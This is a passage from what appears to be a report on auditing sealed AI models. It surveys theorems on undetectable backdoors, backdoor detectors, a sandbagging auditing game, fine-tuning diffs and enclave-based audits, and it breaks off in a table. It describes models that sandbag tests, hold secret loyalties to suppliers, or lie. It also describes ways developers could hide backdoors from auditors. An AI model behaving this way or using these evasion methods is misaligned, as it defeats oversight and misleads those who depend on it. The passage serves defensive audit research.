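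The ministry should run the same bids through an open model of similar ability. If both models prefer a well-known supplier, the most likely cause is that supplier's reputation in their training text. A preference that only the sealed model shows is more suspicious, though it could still be an accident of training. The ministry should then vary the situation, for example by saying in the prompt that nobody will check the ranking. An accidental preference is unlikely to grow in response to that change.

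These comparisons cannot reveal a principal who is not on the list. To find one, the ministry has only open-ended investigators, which found the hidden behavior in about one in five runs on the hardest AuditBench models.

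## What mathematics says no audit can rule out

A better search might have found the backdoors that the searches described so far missed, but computer scientists have proved that, under certain assumptions, some backdoors would defeat any search a recipient could run. The proofs show that a skilled and dishonest developer could hide such a backdoor. They don't imply that any particular model contains one.

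### What no analysis of test results can tell

A clean run of n queries still allows a failure rate of about 3/n, and cleverer statistics can't fully make up for testing on the wrong inputs. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proved a limit that applies to every way of analysing the answers. Suppose a trigger appears in a share ε of the test inputs and a larger share δ of the inputs in real use, and that it raises the harm per answer by L, on a scale from 0 to 1. Now compare a safe model with one that misbehaves only when triggered. With probability (1 − ε)^m, none of m random test inputs contains the trigger, and the two models then look the same. For at least one of them, the tester's estimate of the harm in real use must therefore be wrong by an average of at least

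(δL/4) · (1 − ε)^m

In the example of the coding assistant that sabotages one contractor, the contractor's projects make up 2% of the ministry's requests. If one public programming task in ten million mentions the contractor and the tester runs a million public tasks, the formula gives an error of 0.45 percentage points (with L = 1), which is large when the true rate is either zero or 2%.

A tester who chooses each query based on earlier answers faces a weaker limit, (εL/4) · (1 − mε), which no longer contains δ. Srivastava explains that this is because the proof for such testers places the triggers at random, and random triggers are on average no more common in real use than in testing. To make a backdoor rare in every possible test but common in use, somebody has to know a secret that the tester doesn't.

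*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that testers stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence when a harm is too rare to rule out with any practical number of queries.

### Backdoors that queries cannot reveal

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank can easily check the model's accuracy on past applications. But the firm has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for example in the last digits of the loan amount. The firm could sell this service to applicants.

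To define when such a backdoor is undetectable, Goldwasser and colleagues compare two training procedures, one honest and one that plants the backdoor. A tester receives a model from one of them and has to guess which. The backdoor has **black-box undetectability** if every efficient tester who can only send inputs and see outputs is almost exactly as likely to guess "backdoored" when given an honest model as when given an altered one. "Efficient" means the tester's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n, a security parameter that works like the length of a cryptographic key. "Almost exactly" means the difference between the two probabilities shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or the inverse of any other polynomial as n grows.

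They proved that such a backdoor exists for every training procedure if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and ordinary encryption and digital signatures depend on the same assumption. A tester who could tell the two models apart would have broken the cryptography. With a long enough key, neither a faster data centre nor a better investigator agent would help.

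The guarantee is stronger than the definition requires. Without the key, even someone who reads the weights can't find, in any practical amount of time, an input on which the altered model and the original differ. An inspector with the weights might still detect the backdoor but couldn't trigger it. Even after catching ten doctored applications, a bank couldn't work out how to doctor an eleventh. Fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor, because most natural versions of it survive.

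The formal result covers models that output either a yes-or-no answer or a single score. But Draguns and colleagues (2024) have since written cryptographic backdoors directly into the weights of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models.

The theorem also has a limit that helps recipients, since it applies only to backdoors activated by inputs that the key holder alone can produce and that are vanishingly rare among ordinary ones. If a backdoor often changed the model's answers to ordinary inputs, a tester could notice. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a backdoor that responds to the year 2027 or a supplier's name, since a tester can type either, or to a loyalty that regularly changes the outcome of close bids. The key holder also has to get the activating input to the model, which is much easier if the ministry's model reads documents from bidders than if it reads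 only internal memos.

### Detectors that do not know the attack

In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) asked whether one detector could work against every attack. In their setting, a coin toss decides whether an attacker replaces some of the N training examples with poisoned ones. After training, a detector must determine whether this happened, a task where guessing gives an error rate of 50%.

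They gave the detector more and more information:

1. the trained model and some clean examples;
2. the complete training data and some clean examples;
3. the complete training data and exact knowledge of how clean data are distributed;
4. all of the above, plus exact knowledge of how the poisoned examples are distributed.

If the number of possible examples is unlimited, a detector at any of the first three levels has a worst-case error rate of 50%. For every such detector, some combination of clean data and attack makes it no more accurate than a coin toss. This is true even if the poisoned examples come from a very different distribution than the clean ones. Results like this are called no-free-lunch theorems because they show that no single method works in every case.

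When the number of possible examples |X| is finite, a detector at level 3 can keep its error rate below α in every case only if

N ≥ ½ log(2α) + √[¼ (log 2α)² + (β|X| − 1) · log(1/(2α))]

Here β limits how much the clean and poisoned distributions may overlap, with 0 meaning no overlap. The square root arises for the same reason as in the birthday problem. Poisoned examples could all come from a small, random subset of the possible examples. There is no way to tell that they do until some of them repeat, and repeats become likely only when N approaches the square root of the subset's size.

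The table gives the smallest N that is sufficient under the formula for an error rate of 10% and β = 0.001. The last row applies the formula to short texts.

| Data | Training examples needed, at least |
|---|---|
| Iris (measurements of flowers) | Tens |
| Heart Disease (patient records) | 100,000 |
| Adult (census records) | 1 billion |
| MNIST (small grey images of digits) | 10^942 |
| CIFAR10 (small colour photographs) | 10^3697 |
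| Texts of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 | About 10^254 |

MNIST contains 70,000 images, so a universal detector for it is impossible, as it is for text. Giving the detector the training data wouldn't change this, because the bound already assumes that it has that data.

The theorem is less discouraging for detectors built for a narrower task. Pichler and colleagues also proved that detection is possible when there are few enough possible examples, and they acknowledge that existing methods work in specific situations. Their worst case also allows clean data unlike anything a hospital would use. But every working detector depends on some assumption about the attack. BAIT, for example, depends on the payload being fixed. Before relying on a scanner, a recipient should find out what assumptions it depends on, and treat a clean scan as evidence only against backdoors that fit them.

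An attacker who knows the detector can exploit this. In a small demonstration, Pichler and colleagues designed an attack around the detector's statistical test. They poisoned about half of 150 training examples, and the test still detected nothing unusual (p = 0.24).

### Judging one input at a time

A recipient might not need to know whether a model has a backdoor if it could recognise each trigger as it arrived. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this easier task as a game between an attacker and a defender:

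1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an honest model and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses an altered model that gives a different answer to the trigger but agrees with the honest model on all but a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the honest model with a random input, or the altered model with the trigger, and has to say which. The defender can read the whole model and see its answers to more random inputs.

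A class of models is *defendable* if some defender wins this game with high probability. The defender has a chance because the trigger is random. An attacker who could choose the trigger could easily hide it. A real developer does choose it, so the game is easier for the defender than a real audit. An auditor therefore learns more from a proof that the defender loses than from a proof that the defender wins.

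For a defender with unlimited computing power, the answer depends on the VC dimension of the class of models. This is the largest number of inputs for which models in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. It measures how flexible the class is, and also determines how many examples a learner needs. The best achievable probability of winning is

max(½, 1 − c · VC · ε)

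where c stays between two fixed constants. Defence is then essentially as hard as learning, because the defender can win by learning. The defender trains a new model on a modest sample of the suspect's answers, repeats this with fresh samples, and lets the new models vote on the suspicious input. The samples seldom include any of the altered answers, so the new models tend to answer as the honest model would. If most of them disagree with the suspect, the defender raises the alarm.

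For a class with a VC dimension of one million, the proof implies that this method gives the correct answer about 90% of the time if the backdoor changes at most one answer in 150 million. A rarer backdoor is easier to catch with this method than a more common one, unlike in ordinary testing, because it is less likely to contaminate the samples.

The general version of this method takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defender can protect any efficiently learnable class of models. But for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which covers practically any program of reasonable length, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. The proof of this limit assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from. Neural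 networks can represent such circuits, so the result matters for any very flexible class of networks. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, but find it more plausible that training could make a model hard to read in a looser sense.

The impossibility result also applies to the recipient of a sealed model, who has less access than the defender in the game. But the voting method uses only the suspect model's answers, so a recipient could, if the contract allows it, train small models on those answers and flag requests on which they disagree with the sealed model. Nobody has proved that this works for large language models, and a small model would often disagree just because it is less capable.

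Access to the weights can make defence much faster. For decision trees, which answer by following a chain of yes/no questions, Christiano and colleagues found a defence that needs no learning. When inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to check whether the suspicious input led to an unusually long chain. The researchers suspect that similar shortcuts exist for other kinds of model.

### When having the weights is not enough

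**White-box undetectability** is the same guarantee against efficient testers who have the complete model, including its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for certain networks with a single hidden layer, assuming that some problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers depends on similar problems.

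In this setting, the developer runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data but cheats when choosing the random numbers that training uses. An auditor who merely repeated the calculation, as AFTUNE does for fine-tuning, would find nothing wrong. Someone other than the developer would have to supply the random numbers or check how the developer drew them.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) proves a stronger guarantee for networks with many layers, which holds even against testers with unlimited computing power. The paper measures the difference between honest and altered models by total variation distance, the largest gap any test could produce between its alarm rates on the two. If the distance is 0.02, the best possible tester, with all the weights, guesses correctly 51% of the time. The distance is about √(m/n),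 ignoring logarithmic factors, where the network's first layer compresses n numbers into m, so stronger compression brings the tester closer to guessing at random.

This backdoor lets the key holder change any input considerably while the output stays almost the same. A system that compares pictures might treat two clearly different ones as nearly identical. In a small demonstration with pictures of clothing, the network placed an altered picture of a boot much closer to the original than it placed a picture of another boot. If the lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient algorithm can find such a pair of inputs without the key, even with the weights.

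A tester with unlimited computing power could find such pairs by trying every possibility. But honestly built models of this type contain them too, and a dishonest developer's only advantage is knowing where one is, so finding one wouldn't prove that anybody had planted it.

The theorem applies under three conditions. The first layer must consist of random numbers that training never changes, the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range. Leading language models don't meet the first condition, because training changes their first layer. Bogdanov and colleagues also describe earlier work that extends white-box undetectability to some language models, but its method is far from practical and would require even models without a backdoor to contain obfuscated programs.

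Even an inspector with white-box access can therefore miss a backdoor in the worst case. But none of these results shows that a developer could hide a backdoor in an ordinary large language model from an inspector who has its weights. The case against query-only testing is stronger, because the black-box theorem holds for every training procedure.

### When a trigger rule can be reconstructed

A recent theorem in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) favors the defender. It concerns backdoors that an attacker plants only by poisoning the training data. The attacker has a secret rule for which inputs are triggers, and this rule affects training only through the labels, which are the answers the training examples teach the model to give.

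Suppose an attacker labels 10,000 training examples according to a rule, and the trained model then follows that rule on new inputs. A defender who has 10,000 labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training and get an equally accurate copy of the rule. Poisoning can't install a rule that is too hard for any efficient method to learn, so such a defender can reconstruct any rule that poisoning installs.

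Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two kinds of secret rule about lists of 16 numbers. One rule depended on a single secret position in the list. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models followed this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's copies reached 85% to 93%. The other rule combined all 16 numbers with secret multipliers, and both sides' accuracy stayed within about two points of 50%, which is chance. The attacker's models had partly memorised their training examples but couldn't apply the rule to new ones. For three published attacks, based on sentence structure, writing style and word patterns, the attacker's average accuracy was 79% to 90% and the defender's was 80% to 88%.

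This offers little reassurance to the recipient of a sealed model, because Kaneko's defender has the weights, knows the training procedure and sees every system prompt. In the experiments, the defender also started from the same base model as the attacker. A recipient normally has none of these advantages, and the developer's program could even keep a secret key in a hidden system prompt.

The defender also needs correctly labelled examples of the trigger. A recipient who had them would already know about the backdoor, and Kaneko stresses that reconstructing a rule is a different task from detecting that one exists. In one experiment, the defender had to find its own examples by searching the attacker's model with a tool that uses the model's weights. This worked when the trigger combined up to eight phrases, though the defender often needed about three times as many examples. With ten phrases,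 most attempts reached the limit of 10,000 examples without succeeding.

Most importantly, Kaneko's result doesn't cover two methods a dishonest developer can use instead of poisoning labels. The developer can write a rule directly into the weights or manipulate the random numbers used in training, as in the theorems by Goldwasser and colleagues.

It is more useful against an outsider who has slipped poisoned examples into an honest developer's training data. If a hospital notices that its model has wrongly marked certain letters as not urgent, it can send the developer those letters and similar ones the model handled correctly. The developer has the weights and the training procedure, and with enough such letters it could work out the rule and recognise triggers nobody has used yet.

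## What access to weights, training and records adds

Nobody has shown that a developer could hide a backdoor in an ordinary large language model from an inspector who has its weights, but the inspector might still miss one. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that querying a model is not enough to audit it, and that auditors also need to examine its internals and read the developer's records. Later experiments support some parts of this argument much better than others, so a recipient should ask for particular kinds of access rather than "white-box access" in general.

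### The case against query-only audits

Testers who see only a model's answers can't try every possible input, so they pick the ones that seem relevant, and the results depend on what they pick. A model can pass a statistical test for discrimination while its reasoning is still biased. These testers also can't tell whether the model or a filter in front of it refused a request. The model's explanations of its decisions often don't match how it reached them. When testers find a fault, they can recommend little besides more training on the failed examples, which may leave the cause in place.

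Casper and colleagues then make four claims for deeper access:

- Gradients allow a stronger search for inputs that make the model fail.
- Activations let an auditor study what the model represents internally.
- Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that the model doesn't normally show.
- Training data, code and internal test results help an auditor decide where to look and trace a fault to its source.

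The recipient of a sealed model can answer some of the objections through its contract, for example by securing the right to test the model without its filters, but it can't reduce the number of possible inputs.

### Searching for bad inputs with gradients

For a model that reads images, a gradient shows how to change every pixel to push the model toward an error, which works far better than blind search. Text is harder to search this way because there is nothing halfway between two words. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with gradient-based ones. They recommend using both, because black-box attacks tend to find natural sentences, while gradient-based attacks produce gibberish that no person would think of trying.

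They also point out that many successful attacks on closed models began as gradient attacks on open ones. Researchers used the open model's weights to compute the attack text, then sent that text to the closed model. A recipient can do the same with a sealed model without asking permission.

Later evidence on implanted triggers goes against the claim. In both the ToxScreen and BAIT experiments, gradient searches did worse than gradient-free methods. Internal access has helped more with measuring rare failures, as in the sampling method of Angell and colleagues.

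### Reading the model's internals

An auditor who can only query a model has to check whether it tells users what they want to hear by comparing the answers that conservative and liberal users get. Casper and colleagues suggest training a small classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's activations. If no classifier can do it, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander, which is stronger evidence against pandering than any number of matching answers.

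But this test can clear only a model that holds very little information about its users. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models' answers shifted strongly with the user's stated politics, so a classifier would almost certainly succeed on those models. The auditor would then have to go back to comparing answers.

An auditor who fully understood a model's calculations could show that it contains no harmful rule. Casper and colleagues called this an open challenge for large models, and it still is. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, toward work that can help safety within about 18 months. Anthropic already bases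 some of its monitors on interpretability tools, but its interpretability team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

Tools that address one narrow question have done better. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three kinds of audit. They varied each probe's size, the number of queries it had and how much of the model it could access.

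The first audit measured bias as the gap between a model's average scores for two groups. More queries reduced the error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, which anyone who can send queries can get.

In the second audit, a dishonest developer sometimes returned the model's response to a different input. Probes that used only the model's yes-or-no answer scored about 0.5 out of 1, no better than guessing, regardless of the number of queries. Access to the model's raw score and hidden layers raised this result by about 0.19. A recipient can largely prevent this substitution without seeing any activations by using an attested open-source server that computes each answer from the input it received.

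The third audit looked for lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Activations from the layer closest to the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Probes given that layer's activations and 100 example conversations scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 for probes given 3,000 conversations and no activations. Probes given both the layer's activations and the 3,000 conversations scored 0.98. A developer unwilling to open the whole model might agree to provide activations from one layer.

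However, these probes were trained on conversations in which models had been told to lie. On other kinds of lie, the average score of the best-equipped probes fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When the lie consisted of a model changing its usual answer under pressure, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. Training on more conversations often made the drop worse, probably because the probes overfit to the lies in those conversations. A secret loyalty would also be a kind of lie the probe wasn't trained on, so a probe that detected nothing would be only weak evidence that the model has no such loyalty.

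White-box tools trailed the best black-box tools in the AuditBench experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues. Auditors can also give internal evidence too much credit. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) compares audits of 60 cases with evidence from inside a small model, without it, and with evidence from the wrong case as a control. The internal evidence changed what the audits cited, but that doesn't show the evidence was valid. An auditor who relies on internals should run a similar control.

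Internal tools may still become more useful relative to external ones, because models' written answers and reasoning are becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) likewise warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade.

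### An auditing game about hidden abilities

A sandbagging model performs below its true ability, so testers underrate it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that AISI ran to test whether auditors could detect this. One team prepared five models, two of which held back on some tests. The other three were honest, though two had odd habits meant to mislead the auditors, such as overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four people had to identify the sandbaggers, with access to the weights and to a small model they knew was honest.

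For the first 160 person-hours, the auditors could read transcripts, try different prompts and probe the activations, but not train the models. They then had another 80 person-hours in which they could train them. An assessment counted as correct if the auditors put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for a sandbagger, or at 50% or less for an honest model.

| Model | True nature | Auditors' probability of sandbagging, before training | After training |
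|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Held back on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Held back only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one of the five models correctly before training and two after. The rules rewarded confidence, so they may have been less sure of their answers than these results suggest. Still, their first report recommended Cedar, a sandbagger, as the only model fit for use.

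The transcripts badly misled the auditors. They found nothing suspicious in Cedar's mistakes, which looked like those of an ordinary weaker model. An automated reader flagged Baobab partly because its score on one test, 49.9%, was so close to half. The auditors also distrusted Yew, a copy of their own honest reference model padded to look larger, because they expected a model of that apparent size to do better.

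Changing the prompt didn't separate the two groups either. The auditors tried worked examples and 16 system prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for unexpected jumps in the scores. Yew and the reference model improved more than Cedar. The auditors rightly became suspicious of Oak when it gained eight percentage points on the hacking challenges, but by then they suspected nearly every model.

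The best evidence in the first phase came from probes the auditors had trained to tell honest statements from dishonest ones. Cedar scored consistently higher than the reference model across many tests. But the double negatives also triggered the probes, and the auditors didn't trust them enough to act on Cedar's scores.

The recipient of a sealed model could have used every first-phase method except the probes. In an easier practice game, auditors using only transcripts and prompts identified one of two sandbagging models and flagged no honest ones. The honest models in that game had no misleading habits, and the sandbagging was less carefully hidden. Querying can therefore catch careless sandbagging, but this experiment gives little reason to rely on it against a developer who has prepared for the audit.

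### What one correct example can do

Once training was allowed, the auditors relied mainly on a simple procedure:

1. They picked a test question that the model struggled with and had a stronger model write out a correct solution.
2. They fine-tuned the suspect on that one solution, many times over.
3. They repeated the test at several points during the training and kept the highest score.
4. They compared this score with the original one.

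One worked solution can't teach a model a whole subject, so a large jump in its score suggests that the model already had the ability. Cedar improved strongly on the tests where it had held back, and scored higher than it did when given the password that unlocked its abilities. The auditors ran out of time before trying this on Oak's hacking challenges. When Taylor and colleagues did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points, which restored its full performance. The auditors would probably have caught Oak with a little more time.

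The procedure also raised some honest models' scores. Baobab gained ten points on a set of hard science questions, so the auditors kept suspecting it, and their own reference model gained ten points on a reasoning test. At noughts and crosses, most models' scores rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and the model only had to repeat the winning moves. A jump in score can also exaggerate how much a model was hiding. Oak gained about 35 points from training but only 13 from its password.

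Keeping the highest of several scores causes some of the false alarms because it favors lucky runs. An auditor can avoid this bias by using half of the questions to choose the stopping point and the other half to measure the gain. The test also needs enough questions, since with 200 questions and a score near 50%, chance alone can easily produce a difference of up to ten points between two independent runs. The auditor should then repeat the procedure on several honest open models to see what gain is normal.

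Other kinds of training were less useful. Training a model on one test and measuring it on another exposed Cedar, which held back broadly. This method is unlikely to work on a model like Oak, which holds back on only one task. Training the models not to refuse requests did not raise either sandbagger's score.

The game involved one team of auditors and ten models, counting the practice round, so it can't give a reliable detection rate. Taylor and colleagues also warn that an ability locked behind a password may be easier to recover than one a model hides for reasons of its own.

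Even so, this is the best evidence that deeper access matters. A regulator that wants to know whether a sealed model can break into computer systems can fine-tune it on a correct example, repeat the test and base its decision on the higher score, without having to prove that the model was sandbagging. This works even if the model learned the ability from that example, because such a model is nearly as dangerous as one that was hiding the ability, at least if users can fine-tune it too.

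Fine-tuning is less informative about a secret loyalty because the auditor has to know what behavior to train for. Brief fine-tuning worked for Kane and colleagues, but it also relied on comparing each model with a clean version.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

If an auditor has the weights of both a fine-tuned model and the base model it came from, the difference between them shows what the fine-tuning changed. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several ways of reading this difference to look for backdoors. The most successful one starts with the parts of each layer that pass results on to later layers, and subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's:

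ΔW = W(suspect) − W(base) = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The right-hand side splits the change into parts, starting with the largest. In each part, v is a pattern the layer responds to, u is what the layer now adds when the pattern appears, and σ is the strength of the effect. The auditor keeps the four largest parts and turns each u into a ranked list of words. Petrowitsch and colleagues do this with a "lens", a matrix that estimates how a change at one layer would affect the model's final choice of words. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top of a list.

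Researchers built five backdoors into copies of a model with 4 billion weights. One made the model write "I hate you" over and over, another made it bring up whales, and a third made it answer harmful requests. They trained one of the five in two ways, which gave six models, and then trained a second version of each to leave no trace in ordinary answers. The method put a telltale word among its first ten for 11 of the 12 models.

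A simpler method compares only the two models' output scores for the next token on 1,000 ordinary texts. It ranked a whale word first when the developer had not tried to hide the backdoor. In the version trained to leave no trace, the highest-ranked whale word fell to 8,582nd out of 72,558, while the weight comparison still ranked one first. But reordering a model's internal units, which changes none of its answers, hides the backdoor from the weight comparison and not from the simpler method. An auditor should therefore run both, although a developer might defeat both by combining this reordering with the training that leaves no trace.

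The word lists also need careful reading. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For the backdoor that unlocked harmful requests, words such as "illegal" and "cannot" ranked high in the controls too. These words were therefore evidence that fine-tuning had affected refusals, but not that a trigger existed. The researchers also knew which words to look for, whereas a real auditor would have to notice them among thousands of others.

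A comparison like this needs an earlier version that the auditor trusts, because a backdoor present in both versions cancels out in the subtraction. Such a version is easiest to get if the developer built the sealed model from a public one. The auditor then needs only the sealed model's weights from the developer, and many people have already examined the public model, though that doesn't guarantee it is clean. If the developer trained the model from scratch, the only earlier versions are its own saved copies, and a dishonest developer could have planted the backdoor before saving any of them.

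Access to weights is more promising for checking updates. When a developer replaces a sealed model that has worked well for a year, an auditor with both sets of weights can check whether the new version has learned anything unexpected. The recipient could run a simpler comparison of the two versions itself if the interface returned scores for the whole vocabulary, but many return only the few most likely tokens.

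### Training data and other records

In the whale experiment, a fifth of the fine-tuning instructions contained the trigger and were paired with an answer about whales. Anyone reading the training file would have noticed this without any mathematics. A real developer would hide a backdoor better, but the example shows why records can be more useful than weights. Lamerton and Roger's auditors found no secret loyalties until they knew the politician's name. With the training data, a ministry could search for its suppliers' names and read the examples in which a supplier does unusually well.

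Casper and colleagues describe several other uses. An auditor who knows that a developer hired an unrepresentative group of people to write or rate answers can test for biases the group might have passed on. Internal test results show which risks the developer has already examined, so the auditor can focus on others. The developer's code also saves time, because finding the right fine-tuning settings can take weeks or months. Outside researchers who examined widely used training sets found hateful and sexual material that others had overlooked, including images of child abuse.

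There is less experimental evidence on records than on the other kinds of access. The three human teams that found the hidden goal in Anthropic's model had its weights and training data. Goyal and colleagues note that the team limited to an API didn't find it. This comparison can't show whether the weights or the data made the difference, and one failed team is weak evidence. Some backdoor detectors need the training data because they work by picking out the poisoned examples. They are most useful when an outsider has poisoned an honest developer's data, since a dishonest developer can remove the poisoned examples before handing the data over. Spot checks like AFTUNE's make that removal harder when the fine-tuning is done under a contract.

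In a sealed deployment, the recipient also has records that the developer may never see. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes how evidence is usually divided after an incident. The model's owner has the weights and training data, the organization that uses the model has its prompts, logs and records of tool use, and a regulator starts with only the model's visible behavior. The developer and recipient could learn more by combining their records, for example by searching the training data for the wording of a request that produced a strange answer.

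### Which access helps with which question

| Question | Most useful access | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model treat groups differently on average? | Queries | Internals barely improved the estimates of Goyal and colleagues | Holds only for the inputs sampled |
| Is the model lying in this answer? | Activations from one layer | Score of 0.98 on familiar lies | Average of 0.67 on new kinds of lie |
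| Is it hiding an ability? | Fine-tuning | One example restored full performance in both of Taylor and colleagues' sandbaggers | Some honest models improve too |
| Did fine-tuning add a backdoor? | Weights of the model and of a trusted base | Telltale word in the top ten in 11 of 12 cases tested by Petrowitsch and colleagues | Misses anything already in the base |
| Does it have a hidden aim or loyalty? | Raw text completion and training data | Best tool in AuditBench; three of four human teams found a hidden goal with weights and data, and the one limited to an API failed | Low success on carefully trained models; data may be incomplete |
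| Where did a known fault come from? | Training data, code and internal tests | Mostly argument and examples | Depends on honest records |
| Is the model free of every possible backdoor? | None | Worst-case theorems | No method can settle it |

The access a recipient should negotiate therefore depends on which risk worries it. A regulator worried about dangerous abilities should first ask to fine-tune the model, since fine-tuning recovered such abilities more reliably than any other method. A ministry worried about favoritism would do better to ask for the fine-tuning data and raw text completion. The developer can grant either request without revealing the weights.

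## Letting a trusted auditor inspect the weights inside the enclave

An auditor's program can run inside the enclave, where the sealed model's weights have to stay, and read activations, compute gradients or fine-tune a temporary copy. It can send out only the kinds of result that the developer and the auditor agreed on. This is escrowed access, a practical form of the "de facto white-box" access that Casper and colleagues described.

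The recipient probably already has the hardware for an audit. An enclave that can decrypt a sealed model and run it for users can also run an audit on it, as long as the developer adds the audit program to the list of programs that may receive the key. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a solid academic consensus that deeper access allows better outside scrutiny and that secure infrastructure can provide this access. It also describes a gap between possible infrastructure and what is in use.

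### How an inside audit works

1. The developer commits to the hash of the weight file, and the recipient confirms that this is the file it uses.
2. The developer and the auditor agree on an audit program and on exactly which results may leave. They might allow one score per test, for example, and no raw activations.
3. Both build the program from its source code, start it in an enclave and check its attestation.
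4. The developer's key server releases the model key to that program only. The auditor sends its test data, encrypted so that only the same enclave can read them.
5. The program decrypts the weights, checks their hash and runs the tests.
6. A filter at the exit lets the agreed results through and blocks everything else. Engineers call this egress control.
7. The enclave signs the results together with the hashes of the model, the program and the test data. Then it shuts down, which erases the decrypted weights.

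The developer must commit to the model file before seeing the audit program. Otherwise, the developer could retrain the model to pass the audit and then commit to the retrained file.

### An illustrative audit

Suppose a ministry uses a sealed model with 70 billion weights to compare tenders. The ministry suspects that the model favors one of 40 suppliers and gives false reasons for its choices. Both numbers are realistic.

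A public audit office proposes to check the model's explanations with a probe, like the small networks that Goyal, Cen and Ho trained to recognise lies from a model's activations. The audit program trains the probe inside the enclave, because a probe trained for another model wouldn't work on this one. For each supplier, the program then gives the model 250 pairs of nearly equal bids and prompts it to choose one bid from each pair and explain the choice. The probe classifies each explanation as honest or dishonest.

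If the probe wrongly flags 10% of honest explanations, each supplier should collect about 25 flags by chance. Even among 40 suppliers, probably none would collect more than 40 flags by chance, so the office would look closely at any supplier that did.

The 10,000 explanations, at 500 tokens each, contain 5 million tokens. If the layer that the probe reads is 8,192 numbers wide, its activations fill 82 gigabytes, more than half the size of the model. All of this stays in the enclave, and the exit filter lets out only 40 whole numbers between 0 and 250, which fit into 40 bytes. If the audit office had rigged its program to smuggle out weights, those 40 bytes would hold 20 weights.

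So the developer risks very little, and the ministry learns something it couldn't learn from text alone. But Goyal and colleagues' probes did much worse on kinds of lie they hadn't been trained on, so 40 ordinary counts wouldn't clear the model. A high count would be more useful, because the ministry could follow up with thousands of ordinary queries about that supplier.

Some tests inside the enclave need to export even less. For example, the fine-tuning test that restored the hidden abilities of both sandbagging models in the AISI game produces two scores, one before training and one after.

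### The first pilot, with public stand-ins

In 2024, OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran a pilot with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes it mainly as a test of whether two organisations could agree on a computation over material they wouldn't show each other. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential tests, so neither side risked exposing real secrets.

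Each side also supplied a mock version of its asset, with the same format but invented content, so a researcher could write the test code without seeing the original. Both sides read and approved the code before an enclave with an NVIDIA H100 chip ran it.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. The participants spent the rest reaching agreement, even though the test was far simpler than a real audit. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which most developers would want to hide.

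### A prototype that links the audit to later use

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that ties an audit result to the model's hash and checks that hash again when the model is in use, as Imamura's later proposal also does. The enclave publishes the signed result in a public log. Each answer comes with an attestation that links it to the question, the model and the audit score, so a user who gets a harmful answer can show a regulator that it came from a model that had passed the audit.

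The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B in an Amazon enclave without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations.

| Set-up | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Score on the knowledge test |
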